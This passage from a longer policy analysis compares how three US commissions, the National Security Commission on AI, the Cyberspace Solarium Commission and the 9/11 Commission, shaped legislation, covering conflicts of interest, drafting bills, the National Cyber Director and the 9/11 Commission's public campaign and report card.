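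Excluding everyone with a financial interest would have deprived the commission of much expertise, since by 2018 companies employed many of the people who had built large AI systems. Members from industry could also describe the government's failures as a customer. Schmidt said many software companies wanted to work with the Pentagon but could not find anyone there to buy from them, and Louie complained that the Pentagon bought software as if it were hardware. Company witnesses could have told officials the same things, but the criticism may have been more persuasive in a report that a former deputy secretary of defense had also signed.

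The conflicts probably did little harm to the advice that Congress adopted first. Most of Langevin's 13 provisions concerned hiring and training government workers, which offered the members' companies no obvious advantage and might have helped the government compete with those companies for talent. The proposals on cloud computing, commercial software and chips deserve more suspicion.

A sponsor could keep most of the expertise and reduce conflicts of interest by hearing company experts as witnesses or paid advisers and giving the votes to people without large holdings in the field. If some executives must be members, they should not vote on proposals that would directly benefit their employers, and the commission should publish their disclosures when it starts work. The rules should be strictest for the chair, who has the most influence over the agenda and the staff. Recusal would not have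 worked well for Schmidt, because his investments were related to almost everything the commission discussed.

### Competition with China

Critics also objected to the commission's view of AI as a contest with China. The Batch reported that some feared the commission's enthusiasm for military AI would start an arms race. EPIC had urged the commission to propose binding legal limits on AI use and was disappointed that the final report contained none. The commission also declined to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

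Congress was partly responsible for this emphasis, because it had asked how to advance AI for national security. But it had also asked about ethics and military risk, so the members could have recommended firmer limits. Schmidt had little sympathy for early regulation. In a December 2021 interview, after the commission had closed, he asked, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens," and warned that rules would slow American companies.

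Winters goes too far in accusing the commission of paying lip service to privacy and accountability while making no specific recommendations to Congress to protect people. EPIC's own summary of the case contradicts this by listing several safeguards from the final report, including mandatory risk assessments for government AI, an independent auditor for AI systems and a larger role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. In its first batch of recommendations, the commission had already asked agencies to document their data and models so that others could trace and audit them.

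EPIC's complaint about binding limits is stronger. An agency can complete a risk assessment and still use the system, and the commission left it to a future task force to recommend any legal restrictions. The commission's choice of oversight board was also optimistic, given that in 2012 Glenn Hastedt had described that board as virtually invisible.

The membership probably explains much of this. The 15 members came from both parties, but few had a professional reason to argue for restricting AI. Their unanimity is good evidence that people in defense and technology agreed on how to speed up adoption, but much weaker evidence of whether a privacy lawyer or an arms control specialist would have accepted the limits they chose.

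Outside praise for the commission needs the same check. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security called its plan "very concrete" and was pleased that so many of its ideas had reached legislation (Simonite, 2021, *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech*). The plan was concrete, but Work, the commission's vice chair, was a senior fellow at the same think tank.

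### The successor

The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt launched a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the same month. His family foundation paid for it. Bajraktari became its chief executive, Rigler remained the spokesperson, and at least a dozen of the commission's staff eventually joined, more than a quarter of the staff named in the final report. Work became an adviser, as did former congressman Mac Thornberry, who had helped get the commission's early proposals into the NDAA.

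The project kept an experienced team together, which most commissions fail to do. But its purpose differed from that of the Solarium Commission's successor. SCSP modeled itself on a 1950s study project that Nelson Rockefeller funded and Henry Kissinger led, and it set out to make new recommendations on a wider range of technologies. This left a gap in the record, because the people who knew the commission's proposals best were working on new ones instead of scoring the old ones every year.

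The project also depended on one donor, who had chaired the commission and still invested in the industry. Rigler said lawyers would closely monitor potential conflicts of interest. Because SCSP was private, outsiders could not check on it using the laws that EPIC had used to check on the commission.

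## Writing advice as draft law: the Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the same defense law as the AI commission. Both gave Congress draft bills, but only the Solarium Commission had members who could vote for them, because four were serving legislators. Its staff wrote bill text for two-thirds of its recommendations, and nine months after it reported, Congress passed a defense bill that contained many of them.

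The memo by FDD is the fullest account of how this happened. FDD houses the commission's successor and employs Mark Montgomery, the commission's former executive director. All ten interviewees listed in the memo worked for the commission or for one of its legislators. They know how the commission operated, but they have little reason to dwell on what it lost. Hearing transcripts, the text of the law and the views of a few outside lawyers provide a partial check on the memo.

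### Members who could write the bill

Congress asked the commission what strategy would defend the country against major cyberattacks and what policies and laws that strategy would require, so drafting legislation was part of its job. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020), the statute also highlighted three strategies to consider: deterrence, international norms, and persistent engagement, which means continually disrupting adversaries' operations instead of waiting for an attack.

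Four of the commission's fourteen members were legislators. Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, a Republican, were the co-chairs. The other two were Representative Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Senator Ben Sasse, a Republican who had written the legislation creating the commission. Four more members were officials from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The remaining six came from outside government and included Tom Fanning, a utility executive, and Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency.

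King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Langevin chaired a subcommittee of its House counterpart. These committees write the NDAA, so both men could work on the bill from its first draft. Montgomery had been the Senate committee's policy director and knew its staff and calendar. One senior director told FDD that having sitting subcommittee chairmen was "the big difference" between this commission and others.

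The arrangement also meant that some commissioners reviewed their own proposals in Congress. When Langevin's subcommittee held a hearing on the commission's findings, he opened it by disclosing that he was a commissioner, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. A legislator who helped write a proposal will champion it well but is unlikely to question it very hard.

FDD also credits the four executive branch members with speeding up implementation. One adviser thought they took part because Congress might otherwise "make laws that they didn't like." They could tell the commission what their agencies could realistically do, but they did not persuade the White House to support the commission's most important proposal, the National Cyber Director. When Congress extended the commission's life in the 2021 NDAA, it removed all four seats.

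### Eleven months of work

Congress authorized the commission in August 2018, but it did not begin work until April 2019. It then published its report in eleven months. Montgomery attributes much of this speed to hiring a chief of staff from inside the government who knew how to arrange offices, a computer network and the transfer of staff. He told FDD that "a shocking number of commissions" spend 12 to 18 months on tasks that should take two. Many of the Solarium Commission's staff came on loan from federal agencies.

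The full commission met 30 times, on nearly every Monday that Congress was in session. King told a hearing that August that attendance was 90 percent (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Findings and Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, 2020). The staff conducted more than 300 interviews for the report. Montgomery estimates that 30 percent of the recommendations, or about 25, came from meetings with people outside government, though nobody can check that figure. The meetings also gave companies a reason to support the result, and the US Chamber of Commerce later endorsed the cyber director.

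The commission took its name and its main exercise from a project that President Eisenhower started in 1953, in which separate groups argued for different strategies toward the Soviet Union. Three of the commission's task forces each developed a strategy. At a table-top event, the staff applied the strategies to hypothetical cyber crises while commissioners and outside experts judged how well they worked. The event exposed gaps between the task forces, and the commission then combined their work into one strategy, "layered cyber deterrence." Under it, the United States would make its networks harder to damage, punish attackers, and promote rules of behavior together with its allies.

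This strategy includes all three options Congress had named. That made it easier to agree on than a choice between them, but it left open how much effort each deserved. The exercise seems to have been more useful for finding gaps than for deciding which approach works best.

The co-chairs encouraged disagreement. One task force leader told FDD that recommendations had to be specific enough for people to disagree with them. Samantha Ravich, one of the outside members, was initially skeptical of the cyber director, and Langevin credits her doubts with making the proposal fit how the White House works. But the members could not agree on encryption, one of the hardest questions in the field, where strong protection for users conflicts with police access to their devices. In their opening letter to the report, the co-chairs admitted that the best they could do was a common statement of principles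 (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2020). This preserved the members' consensus but left Congress without a proposal on encryption.

### Legislation first

The report opens with a short story set after a cyberattack has wrecked Washington. A Senate aide is copying phrases from laws passed after September 11 into a new bill, knowing it comes too late. The commission wanted Congress to have draft legislation before such an attack happened.

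The commission's rule was to ask whether Congress could enact each idea. One director told FDD that "we considered legislation first" and that the commission created every recommendation "with political compromise in mind." The staff eventually turned 54 of the 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. Some of the other 28 needed action by the president, companies or state governments instead.

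The staff wrote these drafts after the commission had finished its report, with help from its general counsel and other legal advisers. Montgomery wrote in his cover letter to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Legislative Proposals* that the commissioners neither edited nor approved them. The accompanying press release describes the same drafts as the commissioners' consensus. The members had agreed on the ideas but not on the wording, which often determines how strong a provision is. The four legislators could still influence the wording as the bill moved through Congress, but the six outside members had much less opportunity to do so.

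Senator Joe Manchin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that reviewed the proposals, called the decision to draft legislation "immensely important." He told the August hearing that commissions often produce advice too vague to legislate, and that writing an idea as a bill forces people to think it through. He said Congress had changed the drafts, "sometimes significantly," but he thought that without them much of the commission's work might already be sitting unused. Manchin was a colleague and friend of King's, but he criticized other parts of the report at the same hearing, which makes his praise more credible.

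### Through the defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee put 11 of the commission's recommendations into its first version of the 2021 NDAA. Many others fell under the jurisdiction of other committees, which had to agree before King and his allies could offer them as amendments. King told reporters that one week's amendments required 180 clearances from Democratic and Republican staff on House and Senate committees, according to FCW's *Lawmakers, White House square off over new cyber post* (2020). The staff needed finished text before they could clear an amendment.

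The House added eleven more Solarium provisions on the floor, including the one creating the cyber director, Defense Daily reported. The House considered more than a thousand amendments to the bill and passed it 295 to 125, according to Vote Smart's *Thornberry on House Passage of FY21 NDAA*.

By then, the White House had threatened a veto. Nextgov's *White House Cites Intel Sharing Efforts in NDAA Veto Threat* (2020) reports that its many objections included two to Solarium proposals for sharing information about cyber threats. One would have created a shared system for government and industry, and the other covered defense contractors. The administration supported the aim but wanted more protection for intelligence sources and methods.

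Both proposals did badly in the negotiations between the House and Senate. The shared system is missing from a list of the act's Solarium provisions published by the Wisconsin political news site WisPolitics. The commission had wanted to require defense contractors to join the sharing program and to allow searches for intruders on their networks, but in the final act Congress only told the Pentagon to study whether such programs were feasible. The White House's objections may have contributed, but contractors had their own reasons to dislike compulsory programs.

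In December the Senate approved the negotiated bill by 84 votes to 13. President Trump threatened to veto it because it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. He then vetoed it, and the Senate overrode him by 81 to 13, according to LegiScan's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*. Including the proposals in a must-pass bill drew them into an unrelated fight about social media, but it also gave them the two-thirds majority needed to survive a veto. A separate cybersecurity bill would have struggled to get that majority.

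### How many provisions?

FDD counts 22 Solarium provisions in the act. The WisPolitics list has 26 entries, and MSSP Alert's *U.S. National Defense Bill Features 77 Cybersecurity Provisions* counts 27 provisions drawn from 25 recommendations.

The totals differ partly because one recommendation can lead to several provisions. Four entries on the list come from a single recommendation to strengthen the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks. One entry only extends the commission's life. The other 25, including those four, cite 22 different recommendations, so FDD's 22 is probably a count of recommendations. MSSP Alert's 25 may be the number of those entries, but its 27 doesn't match anything on the list.

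A larger problem is that all these totals count a study the same as a new power. As the list describes them, 11 of the 25 entries require only a study, review, assessment or report. For example, the commission wanted an integrated cyber center inside CISA, but Congress asked only for a report on the idea. The act also required an assessment of the risks from quantum computing, although the administration had objected to an earlier version because officials had already done the work (the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Issues Statement of Administration Policy on National Defense Authorization Act*).

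Most of the strongest provisions concerned civilian agencies. CISA gained the power to search federal networks for intruders and to issue subpoenas that identify the owners of vulnerable systems. It also got an office for planning cyber defense with industry. All nine entries addressed to the Pentagon called for an assessment, a report or a plan. A defense bill can evidently change policy well beyond defense if the other committees agree.

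FDD's description of all 22 as implemented is therefore too generous. The commission's own first assessment listed only 18 recommendations as implemented. Congress did act on 22 of the 82 recommendations within ten months, but often by asking for more information. That is still a lot for a commission that was not created in response to a crisis.

### The National Cyber Director

The proposal for a national cyber director changed considerably between the commission's report and the law. Langevin, Gallagher and Spaulding (2020) explain in *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act* that the commission first considered a new cabinet department, an independent agency and a post inside the National Security Council. It rejected a department because creating one would delay improvements that the country needed soon. It settled on a separate White House office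 whose head the Senate would confirm, as it does the US trade representative. Confirmation would make the post more permanent and let Congress question its holder. King wanted "one throat to choke," meaning a single official to hold accountable.

The March report suggested a staff of 50. After more interviews, the commission raised this to between 75 and 100.

The White House opposed the idea but was slow to explain why. At the end of June 2020, King said he had heard that the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, was at least skeptical, but had not seen any written reasons. This made it hard for the commission to offer a compromise.

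Republicans in Congress were more specific. At a July hearing, James Comer of Kentucky worried that the office would duplicate existing work, add bureaucracy and limit a president's freedom to set policy. Gallagher replied that he had at first shared the suspicion of new bureaucracy. He estimated that about 75 people would replace the 15 or so then doing the work, at a cost of $10 million to $15 million, and said the president could always overrule the director. Their exchange is in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act* (2020).

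Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, had the narrower concern that a director could become another obstacle to military cyber operations. An earlier presidential directive had required a consensus among agencies, so any one of them could block an operation, until the Trump administration simplified the process. Rounds and Manchin asked the commission to define the job more carefully, and it sent back a more detailed proposal. King assured Rounds that the director would have no place in the military chain of command.

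At that point the Senate's bill called only for an independent assessment of whether to create the post. The House bill contained the full proposal, and negotiators added it to the final act, according to The Hill's *Senate approves defense bill establishing cyber czar position*. The text, now in the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director*, bars the director from interfering with military operations, which met Rounds's concern. It also leaves out several powers the commission had requested.

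| Subject | Commission's proposal | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| National cyber strategy | Lead its development | Advise on its development and coordinate how agencies carry it out |
| Agency budgets | Certify to agency heads and the White House budget office whether each budget fits the strategy | Review budgets and advise agency heads |
| Moving money during the year | Review requests that change cyber funding by more than 5 percent | No specific power |
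| Response to major cyberattacks | Lead coordination | Lead coordination |

The change to the budget power matters because an agency head can ignore private advice from the director. A formal finding sent to the White House budget office could cost the agency money, because that office decides what goes into the president's budget.

The director has little power over regulation either. The director can work with the attorney general, the budget office and others to simplify cybersecurity rules, but cannot change or block another agency's rule. The law also leaves the authority of every agency head unchanged. A clause lets the director issue rules needed to carry out the office's own duties. Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, thought a bold director might use it to claim a broader role.

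In an outside assessment, *The NDAA's National Cyber Director*, Chesney (2020) found that the provision met the commission's hopes on the post's rank and on planning for major attacks, but fell short on national strategy and control over agencies. The director could observe and advise but not force agencies to change their policies, spending or staffing. Chesney still supported the provision, calling it "more than half a loaf."

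Two of the commission's former staff explained the weakness differently. *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work* (Costello and Montgomery, 2021) says Congress intentionally gave the director few independent powers because it usually lets presidents decide how to use their advisers. That may explain what Congress did, but the commissioners had asked for stronger budget powers only five months before the bill passed, and they did not get them.

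As a result, the office depended heavily on the president. Before there was a director, President Biden created the post of deputy national security adviser for cyber and gave it the lead on national strategy. A year after the law took effect, *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* (DeBacker, 2021) still described the director's role as undefined. In October 2025, Ma listed stronger legal powers for the office first among five priorities for Congress and the administration. A 2026 analysis in Lawfare expressed doubt that the office was leading the government's response to the cyber risks of Anthropic's AI model Mythos.

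The drafters also failed to include a clause in the act letting the office borrow staff from other agencies without paying those agencies. The commission had expected the office to rely on such staff and called them critical. The omission was expensive for a new office with almost no money. The House took up a bill to fix this in July 2021 (Congressional Record, 2021), and Congress added the missing clause to the law that December.

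### The part that luck played

At the commission's first meeting, outside experts warned the members that they were attempting the impossible. The members wanted the influence of the 9/11 Commission without a disaster to create demand for their advice. Some factors outside their control helped them.

Cybersecurity did not divide the parties much in 2019. King said that after 30 meetings he still did not know the party affiliation of any of the ten members who weren't legislators. Few members of Congress had fixed positions on how to organize cyber defense, and one task force leader told FDD that this left the commission unusually free to develop its own proposals. A commission on a subject that already divides the parties could copy all of Solarium's methods and still fail to agree.

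John Bolton's abolition of the cyber coordinator's post also helped. Costello and Montgomery give this less weight than Langevin does, because experts had wanted a permanent post for years. Langevin seems more convincing on the timing, because the experts' arguments had not been enough before.

The pandemic both hurt and helped the commission. It published its report on March 11, 2020, during the House's last week in session before it shut down. News of the virus overshadowed the launch, as SiliconANGLE's *Coronavirus pandemic delays urgently needed action on US cybersecurity* (2020) observed at the time. But the shutdowns disrupted lobbying, and Montgomery told FDD that legislators looking for material for the defense bill then found the commission's drafts among the easiest to use.

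The pandemic may have led Congress to give the commission's drafts higher priority, because finished text is most valuable when people can't easily meet to write it. But the drafts still faced competition. MSSP Alert counted another 50 cybersecurity measures in the act that congressional committees had developed themselves. King and Langevin's seats on the relevant committees probably mattered more than the pandemic did.

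### What the method leaves out

A commission that considers legislation first will tend to prefer ideas that fit into a particular bill. Solarium's most ambitious plans for the private sector were left out of the 2021 act. One would have required companies that run the most important infrastructure to meet higher security standards in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. Others would have created a national authority to certify and label secure products and a bureau to collect statistics on cyberattacks. These plans affected many industries and involved several committees, so they were much harder to get approved than a Pentagon study.

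Drafting legislation could not help the commission secure its proposed House and Senate committees on cybersecurity, because each chamber sets its own committee structure and existing committees rarely give up jurisdiction. King said the 180 clearances had convinced him that the new committees were necessary.

Designing every recommendation for political compromise also hides what the commission's members would have recommended if votes were no concern. This matters most for a commission that reports before a crisis, because a disaster can make a politically impossible proposal popular within weeks. Hart-Rudman's plan for a homeland security agency had little support when it appeared, and the commission might have dropped it under a strict rule of political realism.

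A commission can draft legislation without limiting itself in this way. It could publish a separate list of measures it considers necessary but Congress is unlikely to pass soon, with draft text for the most important ones. It should also have its members approve the wording of its main bills and state which clauses are essential. If Solarium had done this for the cyber director, the final act's negotiators would have known in advance whether the members considered the post worth having without its budget powers.

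## Campaigning for the report: the 9/11 Commission

The 9/11 Commission relied on public pressure, whereas the Solarium Commission worked mainly through congressional committees. The 9/11 Commission was the highest rated in Tama's study, despite its congressional origin and broad mandate. It reported almost three years after the attacks, but Congress enacted a weakened version of its main proposal within five months of the report.

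### The White House's resistance

President Bush and Vice President Cheney at first opposed a new inquiry. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, said Cheney telephoned him in January 2002 to urge him not to pursue one, and that Bush made a similar request at a breakfast four days later (Reuters' *Daschle Says Bush And Cheney Urged No 911 Inquiry*, 2002). Cheney denied warning him against an inquiry. In May, when asked about a commission, Bush said that the country was still at war and that nothing should hamper its ability to fight (PBS NewsHour's *President Bush Opposes Sept. 11 Commission*, 2002). He and Cheney preferred to leave the matter to the congressional intelligence committees, which had already started a joint inquiry.

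Daschle was a Democrat, so the White House could treat his request as partisan. That spring, victims' families began pressing for an independent commission, and the White House could not easily call their request partisan.

By October the administration had accepted the idea and was arguing about the terms. Congress's plan let any five of the ten members issue a subpoena, so either party could act alone. The White House wanted to require six votes, according to Government Executive's *White House opposes plan for independent Sept. 11 commission* (2002). Victims' relatives accused the White House of undermining the deal. The final law, which Bush signed on November 27, 2002, required either six votes or the agreement of both the chair and the vice chair to issue a subpoena.

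The law let Bush choose the chair. His first choice, Henry Kissinger, stepped down after sixteen days because the families demanded the names of his consulting firm's clients. Bush then chose Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey who had never worked in Washington. Kean later said the commission was "set up to fail," according to *When Government Writes History* (2005), a memoir by Ernest May, the historian who served as the commission's senior adviser. Each party's leaders had picked five members, money was short, and the report was due during a presidential campaign.

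### How ten partisans agreed

Kean and his vice chair, the former Democratic congressman Lee Hamilton, made the main decisions and appeared in public together. They encouraged the other members to go on television in bipartisan pairs. They hired a single staff for the whole commission, with no assistants for individual members. Kojm and Klein (2017), in *Bipartisan Investigations*, consider this leadership the most important reason the members stayed united. Kojm was the commission's deputy executive director, so he is praising his former bosses, but May gives a similar account.

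Congress had exempted the commission from FACA, which allowed the members to argue in private. Some hosted dinners so they could get to know one another.

The form of the report also helped. Philip Zelikow, the executive director, and May wanted to write a narrative history of the plot and the government's response, whereas most official reports present findings and arrange the evidence to support them. Hamilton saw that a history might at least delay a partisan split, because the members could begin by debating facts. By March 2003, Zelikow and May had an outline of sixteen chapters, but the commission's leaders kept it from the other members until late spring in case an early debate turned partisan.

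The history covered both the Clinton and Bush administrations, so the drafters could balance criticism of one with criticism of the other. They also removed interpretive language, including many adjectives and adverbs.

Several members still had disagreements at the end. Slade Gorton, a former Republican senator, told an interviewer that he and others decided not to write minority opinions because they had come to respect one another. In The Wilson Quarterly, Tama adds that most commissioners can influence policy only through their report and know that dissent will weaken it. Legislators on a congressional committee, by contrast, have other ways to influence policy and can win publicity by breaking with colleagues.

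### Hearings as a campaign

As late as December 2003, commentators doubted that the commission would get much attention, but its public hearings made headlines from January to June 2004. Each hearing opened with a staff statement of what the commission had learned so far, and then witnesses testified. The White House and the CIA had to clear each statement for release, so they had already approved some of the final report's language by the time it was ready.

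The hearings nearly split the commission. Richard Clarke, who had coordinated counterterrorism under Clinton and Bush, testified that the Bush administration had neglected al-Qaeda before the attacks. His memoir had just come out, and the election was months away. In April, the White House dropped its claim of executive privilege and let Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, testify under oath. It also released an intelligence brief from August 6, 2001, that warned of al-Qaeda's intent to attack the United States (Florida Bulldog, 2022).

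That same month, Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed Jamie Gorelick, a commissioner who had been a senior Clinton official, for the legal "wall" that kept the CIA and the FBI from sharing intelligence. The other commissioners, especially the Republicans, defended her. If the Republicans had joined the attack, the commission would probably have divided along party lines.

By the time the report came out, 70 percent of the public said they were following the commission's work closely, whereas most commissions have to find an audience after they publish.

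Kean and Zelikow also made the report easy to buy. They expected a Government Printing Office edition to be expensive and hard to find, so they contracted with the publisher W. W. Norton, which agreed to charge no more than ten dollars. On the advice of Tim Roemer, a Democratic member, the book opened with the events of September 11 instead of the origins of al-Qaeda. Norton had 600,000 copies in stores on July 22, 2004. Over the next eight months, readers bought about two million copies, including other publishers' editions, and downloaded 6.9 million more from the commission's website.

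All ten members signed the report without dissent, and both presidential candidates, Bush and John Kerry, promised to carry out its recommendations. Kean had seen the election as a threat to the commission. Once the report was unanimous, the election helped the commission, because neither candidate wanted to appear less serious about terrorism than the other. If the members had been divided, each candidate could probably have quoted part of the report against the other.

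### The earlier inquiry

The House and Senate intelligence committees had already studied much of the same failure in a Joint Inquiry, which they finished in December 2002. The inquiry's first recommendation was to create a director of national intelligence, which was also the best-known proposal in the commission's report nineteen months later.

The Joint Inquiry's versions of the proposals were not adopted. Some members dissented harshly over who was to blame, and the proposals attracted little public support. In the roundtable by Holsti and colleagues, Erik Dahl uses the contrast with the 9/11 Commission to show how much consensus and public advocacy matter.

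The comparison supports Dahl, but it can't separate the two causes. The Joint Inquiry also had no election to exploit, and the public did not get its full report until July 2003, with 28 pages about possible Saudi support for the hijackers withheld. Its members belonged to the committees that were supposed to oversee the intelligence agencies, so they were poorly placed to judge the whole system. The contrast does show that the idea of a director was not enough, since Congress had the proposal for more than a year and did nothing until a more credible group demanded it.

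### What happened to the director

The proposal for a director of national intelligence had been around since at least 1971. In 1992 the chairmen of the Senate and House intelligence committees, David Boren and Dave McCurdy, introduced bills to create the post, but neither became law.

The existing chief, the director of central intelligence, ran the CIA, managed the loose group of other intelligence agencies and briefed the president. The 9/11 Commission argued that no recent director had done all three jobs well, and that management of the other agencies usually suffered, partly because the director had little legal power over them.

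The commission wanted a separate National Intelligence Director with a staff of several hundred. Congress would give the director the money for national intelligence, and the director would distribute it to the agencies and propose candidates to lead them. The commission also wanted to make the total intelligence budget public, so that Congress could appropriate it openly instead of hiding it inside the defense budget.

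Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed the new post at first, but public support for the report changed their position. On August 27, Bush issued an executive order creating the National Counterterrorism Center, another of the commission's main proposals. By September 9 he also backed budget powers for the new director, according to a New York Times article that Tama cites. In October the Senate voted 96 to 2 for a strong bill by Susan Collins and Joseph Lieberman.

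The Defense Department had the most to lose because several of the largest intelligence agencies belong to it, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Reconnaissance Office. The department complained that a powerful civilian director might neglect the needs of troops in combat. Loch Johnson, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks this was very unlikely, because a president would fire any director who did so.

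The argument persuaded Congress anyway. In November, Duncan Hunter, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, helped block the bill that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. The negotiators ended the impasse by adding a clause requiring the president to ensure that the director's powers did not "abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. Congress then passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act by large majorities, and Bush signed it on December 17, 2004.

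The act lets the director draw up the intelligence budget, but most of the money still goes through the defense appropriation. The director needs a department's agreement to take $150 million or more from it in a year, or 5 percent or more of its intelligence funds. The secretary of defense still proposes the heads of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, but the director must agree.

The public campaign therefore got Congress to create the post of director, but not to give it the powers the commission wanted. Dahl notes that, for many Americans, the recommendations came down to a few simple ideas such as creating a director, which may explain this. Voters could easily see whether Congress had created the post. Hardly anyone outside Washington would have known whether the director could move $150 million or $1.5 billion, and the Pentagon's allies could concentrate on such details. A commission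 that campaigns on a slogan should decide which powers the post must have, and say publicly that creating it without them would not fulfil the recommendation.

In 2011, Kean and Hamilton complained that the director was still not the driving force they had envisioned and that the post's authority over budgets and personnel was "lamentably ambiguous." The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) quotes their complaint and adds that presidents have often relied on the CIA's director instead. The committee still thinks the commission was right to propose the post, and Tama credits the directors with improving cooperation between agencies.

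### The report card

The commission legally closed on August 21, 2004, before Congress had passed any of its recommendations. Its ten members stayed together as a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. The project had private funding, a small office in Washington and a tiny staff, and Kojm was its president. Members testified to Congress and held public sessions on each group of recommendations.

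The project first rated progress in words. It found "minimal progress" on 13 of the 28 recommendations it assessed and "unsatisfactory progress" on five, according to ASIS International's *9/11 Commission Dismayed by Inaction* (2005). Few readers could have told which rating was worse. The project switched to school grades for its last report, on December 5, 2005. The counts below come from that report, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project's *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005).

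| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A- | 1 | Action against terrorist financing |
| B+, B or B- | 12 | Director of National Intelligence; National Counterterrorism Center |
| C+, C or C- | 9 | National security workforce at the FBI; detecting explosives at airport checkpoints |
| D | 12 | Sharing information across the government; a privacy and civil liberties board |
| F | 5 | Radio frequencies for emergency crews; homeland security grants based on risk; publishing the intelligence budget |
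| Incomplete | 2 | A strategy against terrorist travel; reforms at the CIA |

On the usual four-point scale, the 39 completed grades average about 1.8, or roughly a C-minus. "No parent would be pleased with this report card," Gorelick told ABC News (*Former 9/11 Commissioner*, 2005). The White House responded the same day with a list of what it had done.

Congress could raise two of the grades by passing specific legislation. The F for homeland security grants would become an A if Congress passed a House provision, and the F for radio frequencies would become a C if it passed a pending budget bill. This was a clever use of a report card, because it gave legislators a particular vote to cast and a better grade for casting it. Congress passed the budget bill within about two months, though the bill was already well advanced.

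Richard Falkenrath, a former homeland security official in Bush's White House, attacked the report card the next day. In *9/11 Commission* (Falkenrath 2005), he called it superficial and asked how the former members could grade the FBI when they no longer had access to its files or the power to compel testimony. He also asked whether they were measuring real progress or only compliance with their own recommendations.

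He exaggerated in places. He wrote that the former members had nothing to say about renewing the Patriot Act, but the report discusses that debate, and it gives a few sentences explaining every grade. His point about access is much stronger, because the report cites almost no evidence for its explanations. The grades also measured different things. The intelligence budget got an F because Congress had not acted. The privacy board got a D because it lacked staff, money and meetings, and the B for Afghanistan was partly a judgment of conditions in that country. Readers could not tell from a grade alone whether a proposal needed a law, an appropriation or a change in outside conditions.

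These faults were tolerable for a lobbying group, since the report card was meant to embarrass people into acting. But it is a poor record of what the commission achieved, and anyone who uses the grades to judge that has to read the reasons behind them and sort them again.

### The 2007 law

The project closed at the end of 2005, but its list of unfinished recommendations remained useful to Democrats, who promised to enact them. After winning control of Congress in November 2006, they numbered their bill H.R. 1. Bush signed it in August 2007 as the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act.

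The law dealt with several of the card's worst grades. It made homeland security grants depend more on risk and turned the privacy board into an independent agency. It also required the director of national intelligence to publish the total intelligence budget each year, unless the president found that this would damage national security. The first disclosure came that fall. The House Intelligence Committee now thinks the change has increased public trust, and it sees no significant drawback.

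The campaign deserves some credit for this law because it kept a public list of what Congress had not done, and a new majority adopted the list as its program. But the previous Congress had the same list and did not act on much of it. Like Hart-Rudman's plan for a homeland security agency, the proposal needed someone in office who could gain from it.

There is no reliable count of how many of the 41 recommendations the government adopted. Kojm and Klein write "almost all" in one passage and "most" in another, and the House committee writes that the government has implemented "many." Congress never made the largest changes to its own committees that the commission wanted.

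The executive branch also rejected one proposal outright, which was to move the CIA's paramilitary operations to the Defense Department. Bush asked both for their views in November 2004. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, and Porter Goss, the CIA's director, replied jointly that neither wanted the change. It was easy to refuse because the families and the press had never treated support for it as a sign that officials were serious.

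### Was it good advice?

Some critics think the commission succeeded politically despite poor analysis. Paul Pillar, a former CIA official, argues in *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011) that its work was flawed and politicized and served largely to blame the intelligence agencies. He thinks the commission stood out from other panels by playing to emotions and politics. Amy Zegart argues that the changes it inspired have accomplished little.

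In *The Commission* (2008), New York Times reporter Philip Shenon criticized how the commission ran its inquiry. He focused on Zelikow, who had written a book with Rice and worked on Bush's transition team before leading the investigation of an administration in which she was a central figure. Whatever effect it had, this conflict of interest would have been a good reason to choose someone else, because readers can't tell whether a mild passage about Rice reflects the evidence or the friendship.

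Pillar had worked for one of the agencies the commission blamed, but May, who was proud of the report, supports part of Pillar's case. May writes that the report was harshest on institutions, particularly the CIA and the FBI, and gentler on the two presidents and their advisers. He thinks it was "probably too balanced". It left out how little authority Clinton had over his own security agencies, and it put evidence that Bush had wanted stronger action against al-Qaeda in a footnote. The commission's members also avoided the question of whether American foreign policy had contributed to the attackers' anger, because they considered the subject too controversial.

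In some places the report presents two conflicting claims and leaves the reader to choose between them. For example, it says that public suspicion of Clinton's 1998 missile strikes probably affected later decisions about using force, but then quotes his national security adviser as saying he had felt no constraint.

The commission made these compromises to reach unanimity, and it probably could not have succeeded politically without some of them. But they make the signatures of all ten members weaker evidence that the account is complete, since the signatures show only that no member found anything in it intolerable.

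The members also accepted a serious gap in their evidence. Much of the commission's account of the plot came from CIA reports on the interrogation of captured al-Qaeda members, and the agency would not let the commission question the prisoners or their interrogators. May thinks the commission could have won access but chose not to fight for it. Kean and Hamilton later learned that the CIA had videotaped some interrogations and destroyed the tapes in 2005. In 2008 they accused those who had known about the tapes of obstructing the investigation, as The Center Square recounts.

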